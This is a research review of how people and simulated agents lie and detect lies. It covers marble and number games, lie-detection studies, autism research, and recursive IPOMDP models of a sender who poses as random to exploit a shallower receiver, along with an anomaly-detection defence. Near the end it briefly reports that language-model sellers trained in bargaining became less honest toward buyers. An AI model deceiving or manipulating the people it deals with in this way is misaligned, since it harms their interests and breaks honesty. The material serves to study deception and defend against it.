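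Like Ann after many rounds against Ben, the students might have learned their opponent's habits rather than reasoned recursively. This was a problem in Oey and colleagues' 2019 experiments with an earlier version of the game, in which the computer followed a fixed rule. When it was the sender, it generated a second random number of red marbles and reported that number if it was higher than the true one. Otherwise it told the truth. The researchers calculated how someone who knew the computer's rules perfectly would play, and the result looked much like recursive reasoning.

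In the first of those experiments, 193 students played 40 rounds, so they may simply have learned the rules. In the second, after a few practice rounds, the researchers stopped telling players what the opponent had done and showed them only the running scores, every fifth round. The 71 students in the final sample still adjusted to the proportion of red in the box. They would challenge half the time at a report of 5.2 when the box was 20% red, 7.3 when it was half red and 8.8 when it was 80% red.

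Players in the 2022 experiments also did not get this feedback. In the first experiment, they did not improve as receivers over the 100 rounds and improved only slightly as senders, so learning from the opponent seems unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Lying to someone who is wrong about the box

In the first experiment of 2022, both players saw the same box, so a sender might have avoided lies that seemed implausible to him without considering what the receiver believed. He might also have avoided them to feel honest, if claiming nine red marbles feels like a bigger lie when hardly any marbles are red.

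The second experiment gave the two players different information. The receiver saw only some of the marbles, through a window in the box. The sender saw the whole box and which marbles were visible to the receiver. Sometimes the box was 20% red but the marbles in the window were 80% red, so the sender knew the receiver had a false impression of the box. The researchers combined three proportions of red marbles for the box with three for the window, and each of the 258 students played rounds with every combination.

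In *Lies are crafted to the audience* (Oey and Vul, 2021), players gave false reports 40% of the time. What the receiver could see explained about 12% of the variation in the size of their lies, while what the sender knew about the whole box explained only 0.3%. Senders who knew that the receiver had a mistaken belief tailored their lies to that belief.

They also lied more often when the receiver was easier to exploit. The odds of a lie were about 40% higher when the window was 80% red than when it was half red, and about 20% lower when it was 20% red.

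This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that liars use theory of mind. None of the simpler models can explain it, because the senders in those models ignore what receivers believe. A sender could have followed a rule such as "go by the marbles in the window" without thinking about beliefs every time, but he would still have needed some reason to prefer the window to the box he was drawing from. When the researchers asked senders what the receiver believed, their answers mostly changed with the marbles in the window, though their knowledge of the whole box also had a small influence.

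The evidence for deeper recursion is weaker. To fit a lie to the window, the sender only needs to make a first-order belief attribution ("she believes that most of the marbles are red") and expect her to challenge implausible numbers. He doesn't need to think about what she believes about *him*. Oey and colleagues conclude that senders and receivers take at least two steps of reasoning, which is roughly first-order theory of mind by the comparison of scales given earlier. Their experiments don't establish a maximum number of steps.

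### Where do liars look?

Another way to study how deeply people reason is to measure what they pay attention to while deciding. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) did this in *Pinocchio's Pupil* by tracking senders' eyes in a game about a secret number.

The sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver then picks a number. She earns most by picking the secret number, but the sender earns most if she picks a number higher by a known amount (0, 1 or 2, depending on the round). Unlike in the marble game, she can't punish a lie and can only discount the message.

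Suppose the secret number is 2 and the sender wants the receiver to pick 3. An honest sender says 2. A sender who expects her to believe him says 3. If he expects her to see through this and subtract one, he says 4. Each sender in this model assumes that the receiver reasons to one particular depth, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy he would expect a mixture of depths. The reasoning here also starts from a sender who tells the truth, while in the marble game it starts from a receiver who challenges at random.

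Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. When the sender wants a number two higher than the truth, in the only equilibrium his messages give the receiver no information and she always picks 3. Real senders were more honest than that, and their messages still carried information, with a correlation of about 0.3 between the secret number and the receiver's choice.

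When the researchers classified senders by their messages, 18% fitted the honest type, 25% the type who expects to be believed, and 25% the type who expects receivers to discount the message. Another 18% played the equilibrium strategy. The remaining 14% played the best response to what receivers actually did, which requires an accurate idea of how receivers vary.

Eye-tracking gave some independent support for these categories. The main version of the experiment had usable recordings from ten senders, who played 45 rounds each. Their screens showed the payoffs for every combination of secret number and receiver's choice. Senders who seemed to expect the receiver to believe them looked mostly at the payoffs for two choices, the true number and the number they wanted the receiver to pick. Senders who seemed to expect the receiver to discount their message also looked one step further. For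 five of the six senders in these two categories, gaze patterns fitted their own category best, and the sixth sender's nearly did.

This is suggestive, but the sample was only six people. The screen also didn't state how much higher a number the sender wanted, so he had to work it out by comparing payoffs, which meant looking at the true number and the preferred one whatever he thought about the receiver. The extra looks one step further are better evidence of strategic thinking.

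The recordings also showed that senders looked about five times longer at the payoffs for the true number than at those for any other possible number. The receiver doesn't know the true number, so a sender who fully took her perspective would consider the other possibilities more evenly. Senders also looked at their own payoffs at least 40% longer than at the receiver's. They seem to have thought about the receiver but only partly set aside their own point of view, much as senders in the marble game let their own knowledge influence their estimates of what the receiver believed.

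### Effort or guilt?

Pupils widen when people are stressed or thinking hard. Wang and colleagues measured senders' pupils just after the decision and found that they grew by around 2% for each step between the message and the truth. Bigger lies might take more thought or cause more guilt.

The looking patterns suggest, though not decisively, that the effort of lying held senders back more than guilt did. If guilt had held them back, senders who paid more attention to the receiver's payoffs should have told smaller lies, but they lied by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for those who paid less attention. Knowing how much a lie will hurt the receiver may make senders hesitate, but it can also help them design the lie.

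Wang and colleagues built a statistical model to guess the secret number from the message and from which payoffs the sender had looked at longest, and tested it on rounds they had not used to build it. The model was wrong no more than 40% of the time. Real receivers, who saw only the messages, were wrong 58.5% of the time when the sender wanted a number one higher than the secret number, and 77.9% when he wanted a number two higher. Receivers would have earned 16% to 21% more by following the model's guesses.

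This is probably close to a best case for lie detection. The senders had to study the payoffs to find out their incentives, which drew their eyes to the true number. In a version that displayed the incentive openly, the model recovered a smaller share of what receivers were losing. The senders also didn't know that anyone would use their gaze to catch them. If they had, they could have stared at the payoffs for the number they were pretending to have.

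### What these games leave out

In the marble game, the sender can see exactly what the receiver sees, but liars outside the laboratory rarely can. An employee who blames heavy traffic for being late, for example, doesn't know whether his boss drove down the same road. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production* that liars deal with this by considering what private information the listener might have. The employee then has to weigh several possibilities for what his boss knows, while the sender in the marble game has only one.

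A sender who reports seven red marbles also never has to keep his story consistent, because the receiver can't ask a follow-up question. In children, keeping a story consistent was the part of lying that seemed to depend most on theory of mind.

Both games make lying an obvious option. The researchers explained the scoring to students and had them try to win, and nobody's reputation was at stake. In ordinary conversation, people mostly assume that others are honest, and some targets never consider the possibility of a particular deception. Liars may also hold back for moral reasons that matter less in a game. Oey and Vul accept that conscience could limit lying alongside the fear of detection, and their results show only that conscience isn't the whole explanation.

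Switching roles may also have encouraged strategic thinking. A student who has just decided whether to challenge a nine will find it easier to imagine someone else making the same decision. People who only play one side might be worse at this, and Oey and colleagues suggest testing this possibility.

In the marble game, bigger lies always gain the liar more but are harder to believe. Some real lies don't involve this trade-off. For example, a student who is one mark short of passing an exam can gain a great deal from a tiny lie. A receiver who understands this should be especially suspicious of scores just above the pass mark, however plausible they are. It isn't clear how well people make that kind of inference.

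A receiver may also detect a lie but not say so, perhaps to avoid a quarrel or to protect the source of her information. She is then deceiving the liar about what she knows, so he can't treat her acceptance as proof that she believed him. The equations for the marble game don't cover this case.

These results mostly describe averages. A group's average can suggest that its members reason about beliefs even when some do so carefully and others just guess. The marble experiments did not establish which students adjusted their lies to the receiver, or whether those students understood other people better than the rest did.

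## Are good mind-readers better liars and better lie detectors?

To find out whether people who understand others best are also the best liars, or the hardest to fool, researchers have to compare each person's score for understanding other minds with their score for lying or detecting lies. They have mostly studied detection, which nearly everyone does badly.

### How well do adults detect lies?

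In a typical experiment, people watch videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say whom they believe. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled such experiments in 2006 and found an average accuracy of 54%. Wright, Berry and Bird report in *Deceptively simple* (2013) that most experiments come within ten percentage points of that figure. People correctly identify more than 60% of truths but fewer than half of lies, largely because they tend to believe what they hear.

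Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains this tendency by proposing that people believe statements without weighing them unless something makes them suspicious. Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Leakage Enables Lie Detection*, point out that a listener who questioned everything would struggle to hold a conversation. Believing people also leads to fewer errors in ordinary life than in the laboratory. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% in an experiment where half the statements are lies.

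The default assumption that people are honest doesn't explain why listeners detect lies slightly better than chance. Levine argues that most liars are hard to read but a few are transparent. If 8% of speakers gave themselves away and listeners guessed about the rest, the listeners would be right 54% of the time. This fits the findings of DePaulo and colleagues, who examined 158 cues to lying in 2003. Several, such as vocal pitch, were linked to lying, but too weakly to help listeners much.

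In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second analysis, which covered 142 experiments in which 19,801 people judged 2,945 speakers, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. The judges' scores varied no more than would be expected by chance. Speakers varied more in how easy their lies were to detect, and they varied most in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were lying. If judges barely differ in skill, differences in theory of mind can't explain much about who detects lies well.

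### Testing the same people on both sides

One objection to this conclusion is that most of the judges only watched recordings. In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) designed a live game, the Deceptive Interaction Task (DeceIT), in which the same people lied and judged others.

Fifty-one adults filled in a survey of their opinions, such as whether smoking should be illegal in all public places, and then sat in circles of five or six. On each turn, a card told one player which topic to speak on and whether to lie. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others marked the statement as true or false. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

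The judges were right 54.1% of the time, almost exactly the usual figure. Unusually, they called only 46.7% of the statements true. Truth-default theory can accommodate this, because players who know their opponents are competing to fool them have reason to be suspicious.

To compare the players, the researchers had to separate skill from bias. A percentage mixes the two, so they used signal detection theory, which gives each judge two scores:

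d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and F is the share of truths that she wrongly calls lies. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first score, d′, measures how well the judge tells lies from truths. The second, C, measures her bias and is positive if she tends to believe people. (Wright and colleagues describe the signs of C the other way round in their 2013 article, but their formula and data fit this reading.)

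The table gives two imaginary judges who hear equal numbers of lies and truths.

| | Lies she calls lies | Truths she calls lies | Correct overall | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced judge | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trusting judge | 20% | 9% | 56% | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The two judges have the same d′. The trusting judge gets a lower percentage correct only because she so rarely calls anything a lie. If nine statements in ten were true, she would be right 84% of the time and the balanced judge still 60%.

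Speakers get the same two scores, d′ and C. A speaker's d′ measures how well listeners tell her lies from her truths, so a good liar has a low d′. This definition is narrow because it ignores her overall credibility, which C measures. A speaker whom everyone distrusts can still have a d′ of zero if listeners disbelieve her truths as often as her lies.

In the 2012 experiment, people who were better at detecting lies were also harder to read as speakers, with a correlation of −.35 (negative because better liars have lower scores). *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reported a correlation of −.47 in a second experiment with 75 adults. Squaring these figures shows that the two skills shared about 12% of their variation in the first experiment and 22% in the second. The judges in the second experiment were right only 51.5% of the time, not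 significantly better than guessing, although some did better than others.

Other evidence for a link is mixed. Two earlier experiments without live interaction found no link, and neither did another live experiment in which group members judged one another. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes a version of DeceIT that Andreea Turi, Laura Visu-Petra and colleagues ran with 60 people from the community and 80 prisoners in a maximum-security prison. The two skills were correlated in the community group, though not very strongly, but the correlation among the prisoners wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that the link depends on the environment, but finding a significant correlation in only one group doesn't show that the correlation differs between the groups.

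### Is theory of mind what the two skills share?

Wright and colleagues call whatever links skill at lying with skill at detecting lies a "deception-general ability". They expected a link partly because existing theories give theory of mind and self-control a role in both, but they did not test theory of mind. They used questionnaires to measure empathy and the ability to identify one's own emotions, and gave 31 of the 51 players an intelligence test. None of these scores correlated with either skill. In their discussion, they suggest theory of mind, personality and experience as possible explanations for the link.

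The null results for empathy and emotional awareness are also inconclusive. With 51 people, a true correlation of .2 would fail to reach significance about seven times in ten.

Several other explanations are at least as plausible. One is fluency. Players took 6.5 seconds on average to begin a lie and 4.6 seconds to begin a truth, and in the second experiment, it was harder to tell whether players with a smaller gap were lying. A player who knows from experience that liars hesitate could avoid hesitating when she lies and listen for hesitation in others, without thinking much about anyone's beliefs. Another explanation is motivation, since someone who badly wants the £50 may concentrate harder in both roles.

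Attitudes to lying probably don't explain the link. In the 2015 experiment, players who found lying more acceptable were better liars but no better at judging whether others were lying. Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were unrelated to either skill.

The game also gives players less opportunity to use theory of mind than most real lies would. Listeners would normally ask why someone might want to deceive them. In DeceIT, the speaker lies because of a card that nobody else can see, so thinking about the speaker's motives reveals nothing. Listeners have to rely on how the speaker sounds and how good the speaker's arguments are.

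### Lie detection, mindreading and autistic traits

Williams, Nicholson and colleagues (2018), in *Can you spot a liar?*, tested the connection with theory of mind directly. They showed 216 British university students 20 short videos of people being interviewed after an experiment in which they could have cheated. Half had cheated and denied it, and the other half were telling the truth. The researchers knew who had cheated because each interviewee's partner in the experiment was secretly working for them.

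They chose the videos using earlier ratings. Ten showed transparent people, whose behaviour made it fairly clear whether they were lying. For example, one cheat said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, and had to correct himself. The other ten showed people who were hard to read or gave a misleading impression.

The students took two tests of mindreading. In one, they looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. In the other, they watched four silent animations of two triangles and explained what was happening, scoring higher if they accurately described what the triangles believed or intended. They also completed the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire about traits that are more common in autistic people, such as finding social situations difficult. None of them reported an autism diagnosis.

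The researchers scored lie detection by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so guessing would average zero. Students averaged .71 with transparent speakers and −.14 with hard-to-read speakers, who misled them more often than not. The table gives the correlations.

| Lie detection score | Correlation with autistic traits | Correlation with mindreading |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | −.18 | .04 |
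| Transparent speakers | −.26 | .09 |
| Hard-to-read speakers | Close to 0 | −.04 |

Students with more autistic traits were worse at judging whether transparent speakers were lying. Williams and colleagues had predicted that weaker mindreading would explain this, but mindreading scores were unrelated to lie detection, and adjusting for them barely changed the link with autistic traits. When they split the sample randomly in half, the link for transparent speakers appeared in both halves.

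This is the most direct evidence against the idea that better mind-readers are better lie detectors. With 216 people, an observed correlation of .09 is compatible with a true value from about −.04 to .22, so a strong link is unlikely but a weak one is still possible. The upper end of that range is close to the correlations between theory of mind and lying in children, so adults and children may differ less than the null result suggests.

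Williams and colleagues propose that people learn the signs of lying by spending time with others. Someone who avoids company would get less practice, even if she is good at working out what people think. That would explain why autistic traits were linked to lie detection but mindreading scores were not, though the researchers didn't measure how much time the students spent socialising.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the same videos to 27 autistic adults and 27 non-autistic adults of similar age and intelligence. The autistic group scored .46 on transparent speakers and the comparison group scored .72, a large difference. The groups scored almost the same on hard-to-read speakers. The participants didn't take the mindreading tests, so the experiment can't show whether mindreading accounts for the difference. The researchers mention that it could instead arise because judging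 a speaker means keeping several cues in mind at once, which many autistic people may find harder.

Yeter and colleagues did not find the same overall link with autistic traits. They gave 125 adults short detective stories in which a suspect answered an accusation. In one, a woman accused of taking a wallet says that nobody would steal in such a crowd, "especially not for so little money". An innocent person wouldn't know how much was in the wallet. Readers correctly called these suspects guilty 89% of the time, and autistic traits made no overall difference. Readers with more autistic traits did worse when the suspect's reply included both "I" and a word for a mental state such as "think", but the researchers looked for this effect only after seeing their results. Judging written stories is also a different task from reading a person's behaviour on video.

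Autistic traits are a poor measure of theory of mind. In Williams and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between the two was only −.13. Yeter and colleagues cite a review that urges caution about the connection, partly because theory-of-mind tests also depend on language. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Stewart, Wright and Atherton as evidence that theory of mind helps adults detect lies.

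### How well do autistic people lie?

In *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28 studies and found that autistic people can and do lie, though they often find it harder than non-autistic people. Some researchers have claimed instead that autistic people rarely or never deceive anyone.

Much of the evidence comes from hiding games like those in the research on children. In four studies, autistic children were less likely than other children to keep an opponent from a hidden object by pointing to the wrong place. In two others, autistic participants tended to keep pointing to the box that held the object. But some studies found little or no difference. In a recent one, autistic adults deceived a computer opponent as successfully as non-autistic adults, and did so more often when deception was optional and raised their score.

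Even where autistic people did worse, theory of mind may not be the reason. In one game, participants could lay false trails to mislead an opponent. Only 43% of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed, compared with 94% of 16 non-autistic children. But the autistic group did not differ significantly from a group of 15 people with intellectual disabilities, 67% of whom passed. With samples this small, it is hard to tell whether the autistic group had a specific difficulty with beliefs or a more general difficulty with the task.

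Experiments with a forbidden object are more informative because they separate telling a lie from keeping it up. Between 50% and 93% of the autistic children in these studies denied looking at the object, but in three of the studies they struggled to keep up the lie when the experimenter asked what it was. The share who pretended not to know ranged from 7% in a group of 14 to 62.5% in a group of eight. A fourth study found no such difficulty.

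This pattern would fit the idea that theory of mind matters most for maintaining a lie, as it seemed to among children in general, but weaker self-control could also produce it.

Autistic adults' accounts show that willingness to lie matters too. Some describe hiding their diagnosis to avoid stigma. Others describe a moral or even physical aversion to dishonesty, so a person who seldom lies may still be able to lie.

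Training might help to separate these explanations, but the evidence is thin. Bagnall and colleagues summarise an earlier review of two studies, which suggested that autistic children could learn to tell polite lies if adults taught them social rules and rewarded them for following the rules. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, trained three-year-olds to think about other people's knowledge and beliefs. A child who has learned a rule can say that she likes a disappointing present without considering what the giver will believe, but she would probably struggle in a situation that the rule didn't cover.

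### Confidence in one's own lies

Few experiments have compared theory of mind with lying ability in non-autistic adults. In one small experiment in Singapore, 26 students answered questions about themselves, lying half the time. In some rounds they tried to convince a person they thought was watching by video, and in others a lie-detection machine they thought was monitoring their bodies, but both audiences were fake.

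Theory of mind had no clear effect with the human audience, although the researchers had expected it to help. With the machine, students who scored higher on theory of mind were less confident in their lies and slower to tell them. Students who reported paying more attention to their bodily sensations, and controlling them better, were more confident.

We can learn little about lying ability from these results. Nobody judged the lies, so a less confident student may still have been more convincing. The theory-of-mind score also included an empathy questionnaire and a control task about which objects were close together. With 26 people, even the statistically clear effects could easily fail to replicate.

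### What does brain imaging add?

Researchers have also asked whether lying uses the same parts of the brain as thinking about other people's beliefs. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, pooled 45 experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Seven areas were more active during deceptive responses than honest ones: the insula, medial frontal gyrus and supramarginal gyrus on both sides of the brain, and the left superior frontal gyrus.

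Many of these areas are also active during tasks that need self-control or working memory. In an earlier meta-analysis, Christ and colleagues found that 10 of the 13 regions associated with deception were also associated with holding information in mind, suppressing a response or switching between tasks. This overlap fits the view that holding back the truth takes effort, but it doesn't show that liars are thinking about someone else's beliefs.

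The supramarginal gyrus is the brain region most likely to link deception with theory of mind. It borders the temporoparietal junction, which is often active when people think about what others believe. Meier and colleagues conclude that the supramarginal gyrus plays a key role in the social side of deception.

The evidence for this is weak because the same region contributes to many kinds of thinking. An overlap with mentalising may also partly reflect the choice of experiments. One of the 45 experiments used a theory-of-mind task, and others had people judge lies told by someone else. In more than half, the participants lied, often by pressing a button, because the researchers told them to, and some pretended to have poor memory or hearing. It isn't clear that they were trying to change anyone's mind.

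Even a clear overlap would not show that good mind-readers lie better, because these scanning studies compare brain activity during lies and truths, averaged across people. To find out, researchers would have to test whether differences in brain activity between people predict whose lies succeed.

### How can an ability be necessary and predict so little?

Detecting ordinary lies may require theory of mind, but if most adults already have enough of it, having more may not help. In the wallet story, readers had to see that an innocent woman would not know how much money was inside. This requires thinking about what she knows, but nearly every adult can do it. When readers explained their guilty verdicts, they mentioned the slip at least 90% of the time.

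In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the mindreading tests were hard enough to avoid a ceiling effect. Students averaged 25 out of 36 on the photographs and about four out of eight on the animations. But the tests may have measured the wrong thing. Choosing a word for the look in someone's eyes depends on vocabulary and on recognising emotions, and neither test requires students to work out why a speaker would want her listener to believe something.

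Luck also strongly affects scores on lie detection tests. A judge who makes only one judgment can score only 0% or 100% (Levine et al., 2021). Longer tests help, but even on a test with 20 statements, about one person in four would score below 45% or above 65% if everyone had a true accuracy of 54%. If the true correlation between two abilities is .4 and half the variation in each set of scores comes from luck, researchers will find a correlation of about .2.

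Noise can't fully explain Williams and colleagues' result, because performance on the same videos was linked to autistic traits. That makes it more likely that the mindreading tests were at fault, or that people learn to read transparent liars in some other way.

When a speaker gives no useful cues, even an excellent mind-reader has to guess. Liars make cues less useful by anticipating what listeners look for. In the interactive game described in *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive*, speakers chose when to lie, and their behaviour seemed to depend partly on what they thought listeners would expect from a liar. A liar who knows that people distrust hesitation will try to speak smoothly, so a listener who relies on hesitation will miss the lie and may suspect an honest person who is nervous.

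Most of these experiments also prevent listeners from using their understanding of other people, because the listeners can't ask questions, don't know the speaker and often don't know what she would gain by lying. Accuracy can improve when an interviewer chooses questions that honest and dishonest people would answer differently. In the videos from Williams and colleagues' experiment, for example, speakers were asked what their partners would say about the cheating. To answer convincingly, a liar had to think about what her partner knew and whether her partner would tell.

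## What happens when one side reasons more deeply than the other?

In the coin game, Ann's lie fools Ben if he cannot imagine that she is thinking about his beliefs. Over many rounds, every empty box is another hint that something is wrong, but he may still not catch on, because a skilful deceiver can give him an innocent explanation for the empty boxes.

Nitay Alon and several co-authors have used simulated players to study how a player can manipulate someone who reasons less deeply, how reasoning too deeply can lead to something like paranoia, and how a shallow reasoner can defend herself. Alon presents this work as a single project.

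### Beliefs about an opponent's beliefs

The researchers built their players as interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (IPOMDPs). The non-interactive version, a POMDP, models a single agent in a world it can't fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, revises these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected reward over the long run.

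Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, added other agents to this world. An agent now also assigns a probability to each type of opponent it might be facing. A type covers what the opponent wants and believes, which can include beliefs about the agent. Such beliefs could nest forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also defined versions that stop at a fixed depth. Even these are hard to compute, and *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) offers ways to solve them approximately.

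In Alon's simulations, an agent with mentalising depth *k* assumes that its opponent has depth *k* − 1. An agent at depth −1 has no model of anyone and just reacts to what happens.

Suppose a receiver at depth 0 gets an offer *a*. She updates her belief about each type of sender θ by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, h) × b(θ)

Here b(θ) is the probability she gave to that type before the offer, P(a | θ, h) is the probability that a sender of that type would make the offer after the game's history *h*, and b′(θ) is her new probability for that type.

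A sender at depth 1 has more to keep track of. He is unsure what the receiver wants (ψ), and he also follows what she believes about him (β). When she gives the response *r* to his offer, he updates both:

b′(ψ, β′) ∝ P(r | ψ, β, a) × P(β′ | β, a) × b(ψ, β)

The middle term describes how his offer changes her beliefs. Both players see every move and know each other's starting beliefs, so he can calculate what she will believe after any offer. He can then choose an offer partly because of the mistake it will lead her to make.

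The receiver can't do the same to the sender. She only shifts probability among the kinds of sender she considers possible, and none of them thinks about her. She gives a scheming sender a starting probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because updating only multiplies that probability. More evidence makes her more confident in whichever wrong explanation fits best.

Why not add him to the list? To predict him, she would need a model of how he models her, including her list. But her list would now have him on it, so his model of her would need a model of him, and so on without end. She could stop the regress by assuming that he is modelling a simpler version of her. That would make her a receiver at depth 2, who can understand this sender but not one at depth 3. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual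 Anomaly Detection*, argue that this limit comes from the logic of nested models, so more computing power would not remove it. (The receivers in the marble game were better placed, because they knew that senders could lie.)

### Passing for random

The simulated players repeat an ultimatum game 12 times. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as the sender proposed. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

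A receiver at depth 0 expects to face one of three types of sender. The random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers equally often and ignores her replies. The other two are threshold senders, one of whom insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. Both open with an offer near zero, raise it when she refuses and lower it when she accepts.

The receiver can get a threshold sender to raise his offers by refusing them. If he insists on keeping half, she may refuse for about six rounds until he offers her the other half. Refusing has no effect on a random sender's offers, so she accepts any offer worth having.

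A sender at depth 1 can foresee that the receiver will stop bargaining if she thinks he is acting randomly, so he tries to look random.

In the version of the game that Alon and colleagues used to study paranoia, one opening offer can convince the receiver that the sender is random. Threshold senders nearly always make the offer that pays them most. As in the marble game, the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(α × EV). Here α is 100, and EV is what the sender earns if the receiver accepts. Opening with 0.1 earns a threshold sender 0.1 less than opening with zero, so he does it only e^(−10) times as often, or about once in 22,000 games. A random sender does it once in 11. If the receiver starts out thinking the three types equally likely, an opening offer of 0.1 makes her 99.9% sure that the sender is random. An opening offer of zero would make her about 96% sure that he has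 a threshold.

In the simulations, the deceiver opened with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then cut it to the least she would accept and stayed there. These identical low offers don't count against him, though most people would find them suspicious, because a random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times in a row as to produce any other particular sequence. The repetition even helps him pass as random, because a threshold sender would drop to zero once she had accepted 0.1.

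In Alon and colleagues' 2024 simulations, which used slightly noisier senders, a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. Through all 12 rounds, the receiver thought the deceiver was more likely to be a random sender than any other type.

The sender only maximises his own reward, and the researchers did not program him to deceive. They call a policy deceptive if it earns him at least as much as any other policy would, leads the receiver to think some other type at least as likely as his real one, and leaves her with less than she expected. Any policy would meet the condition about belief here, because a receiver at depth 0 gives a depth-1 sender no probability at all. A better reason to call this deception is that he chooses his opening offer for its effect on what she believes.

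A receiver at depth 2 knows this trick and uses one of her own. Even if she would accept any offer, she refuses low ones so that the sender thinks she insists on at least 0.35. Senders who want to keep half then offer her more, but those with the lower threshold, who were already more generous, change their offers little. The sender's lead shrinks, but he still earns more than she does because he never has to offer more than 0.4.

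### Feigned tastes

Lying about what one wants works in much the same way. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. The buyer walks to one and eats it. A seller watches, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for both. The buyer then buys one. The values of the two fruits to the buyer add up to ten, as do their distances and their prices.

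The simulated buyers choose with some random noise, which this example leaves out for simplicity. Suppose the orange is worth 9 to the buyer and is eight steps away, while the apple is worth 1 and is two steps away.

| | Buyer takes the orange first | Buyer takes the apple first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the maze | 9 − 8 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| What the seller concludes | The orange is worth at least 8 | The apple is worth at least 2 |
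| Price of the orange | Just under 8 | 5 |
| Gain from buying the orange | About 1 | 4 |
| Total gain | About 2 | 3 |

After seeing the buyer take the apple, the seller thinks the apple could be worth anything from 2 to 10 to the buyer. The probability that the buyer would buy it at a price of *m* is (10 − m)/8, so the expected income is m × (10 − m)/8, which is highest when *m* is 5. The orange then costs 5 as well. The buyer therefore does better by walking to a fruit he hardly likes, as a house buyer might by pretending not to care for the house.

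A seller at depth 2 expects this. If the buyer takes a nearby fruit, she learns nothing, because he would have taken it whether he liked it or not, and she sets the same prices as before. If he walks a long way for a fruit, she takes this as strong evidence that he wants it, because the walk is too long to be worth making just to mislead her.

Alon and colleagues measured her scepticism by how far the buyer's choice moves her beliefs about the value *r* of the fruit:

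D = Σ p(r | choice) × log [p(r | choice) / p(r)]

The sum is zero when the seller's beliefs do not change. It was above zero for a seller at depth 0 wherever the fruits were, but fell to zero for the sceptical seller in the mazes where bluffing required the least sacrifice.

This protects her without her having to work out whether a particular buyer is bluffing, but she also loses the information honest buyers would have given her. A buyer at depth 3, who knows that she is sceptical, can manage only small deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away.

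Each extra level of reasoning therefore helps less but takes much more computation. An agent at depth *k* has to solve |M|^k planning problems, where |M| is the number of opponent models. With three models, that means nine problems at depth 2 and 81 at depth 4. Both the smaller gains and the added computation affect whether deep reasoning would evolve.

A seller can also profit from watching buyers who know that she is watching. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) analyses a seller who infers buyers' tastes from how often they interact with one another. When the buyers didn't know she had this information, she earned 12.5% more than she would have without it. When they knew and manipulated what she saw, her income fell by at most 3.9%, and she still earned more than a seller who learned nothing. Only some buyers in the model have a reason to manipulate her, so the buyers' behaviour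 stays informative.

Recent experiments with language models show one side gaining at the other's expense, though not necessarily by reasoning more deeply. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained only the seller in a bargaining pair. Sellers became less honest, and with one training method the untrained buyers became more credulous. With another method, buyers who made a deal paid on average slightly more than the goods were worth to them. But a seller could learn what works on buyers without forming beliefs about their beliefs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model buyers behaved as if they were imitating another type of buyer, but they did not do it more when theory predicts a larger gain from it. That looks more like a habit than a calculation about what the seller will infer.

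Theory of mind alone doesn't make the simulated buyers and sellers deceptive; their interests also have to conflict. If both players wanted the same outcome, the buyer could use his model of the seller to show her as clearly as possible what he liked.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A receiver who can't understand a sender who reasons more deeply than she does can still notice that he behaves unlike any sender she knows of. Alon and colleagues compare her to guards in an ant colony. A parasite that looks like an ant may get past them, but it gives itself away by eating when it should be working.

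Alon and colleagues call the defence ℵ-IPOMDP. They published the final version in February 2026. The receiver runs two tests on each type of sender after every round.

In one test, she checks whether the pattern of offers is typical of that type. She simulates many games against, say, a random sender, and compresses each sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The real sequence fails the test if it shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones. She can detect the run of identical offers this way, which she could not do with Bayes' rule.

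The other test compares her total earnings with what she would have earned in the simulated games. If the deceiver opens with 0.4 and then offers 0.1 five times, and she accepts every offer, she has earned 0.9 after six rounds. A random sender would have given her 3 on average, and 0.9 or less in only about 0.3% of games.

A type of sender has to pass both tests in every round:

pass now = passed before AND typical pattern AND plausible earnings

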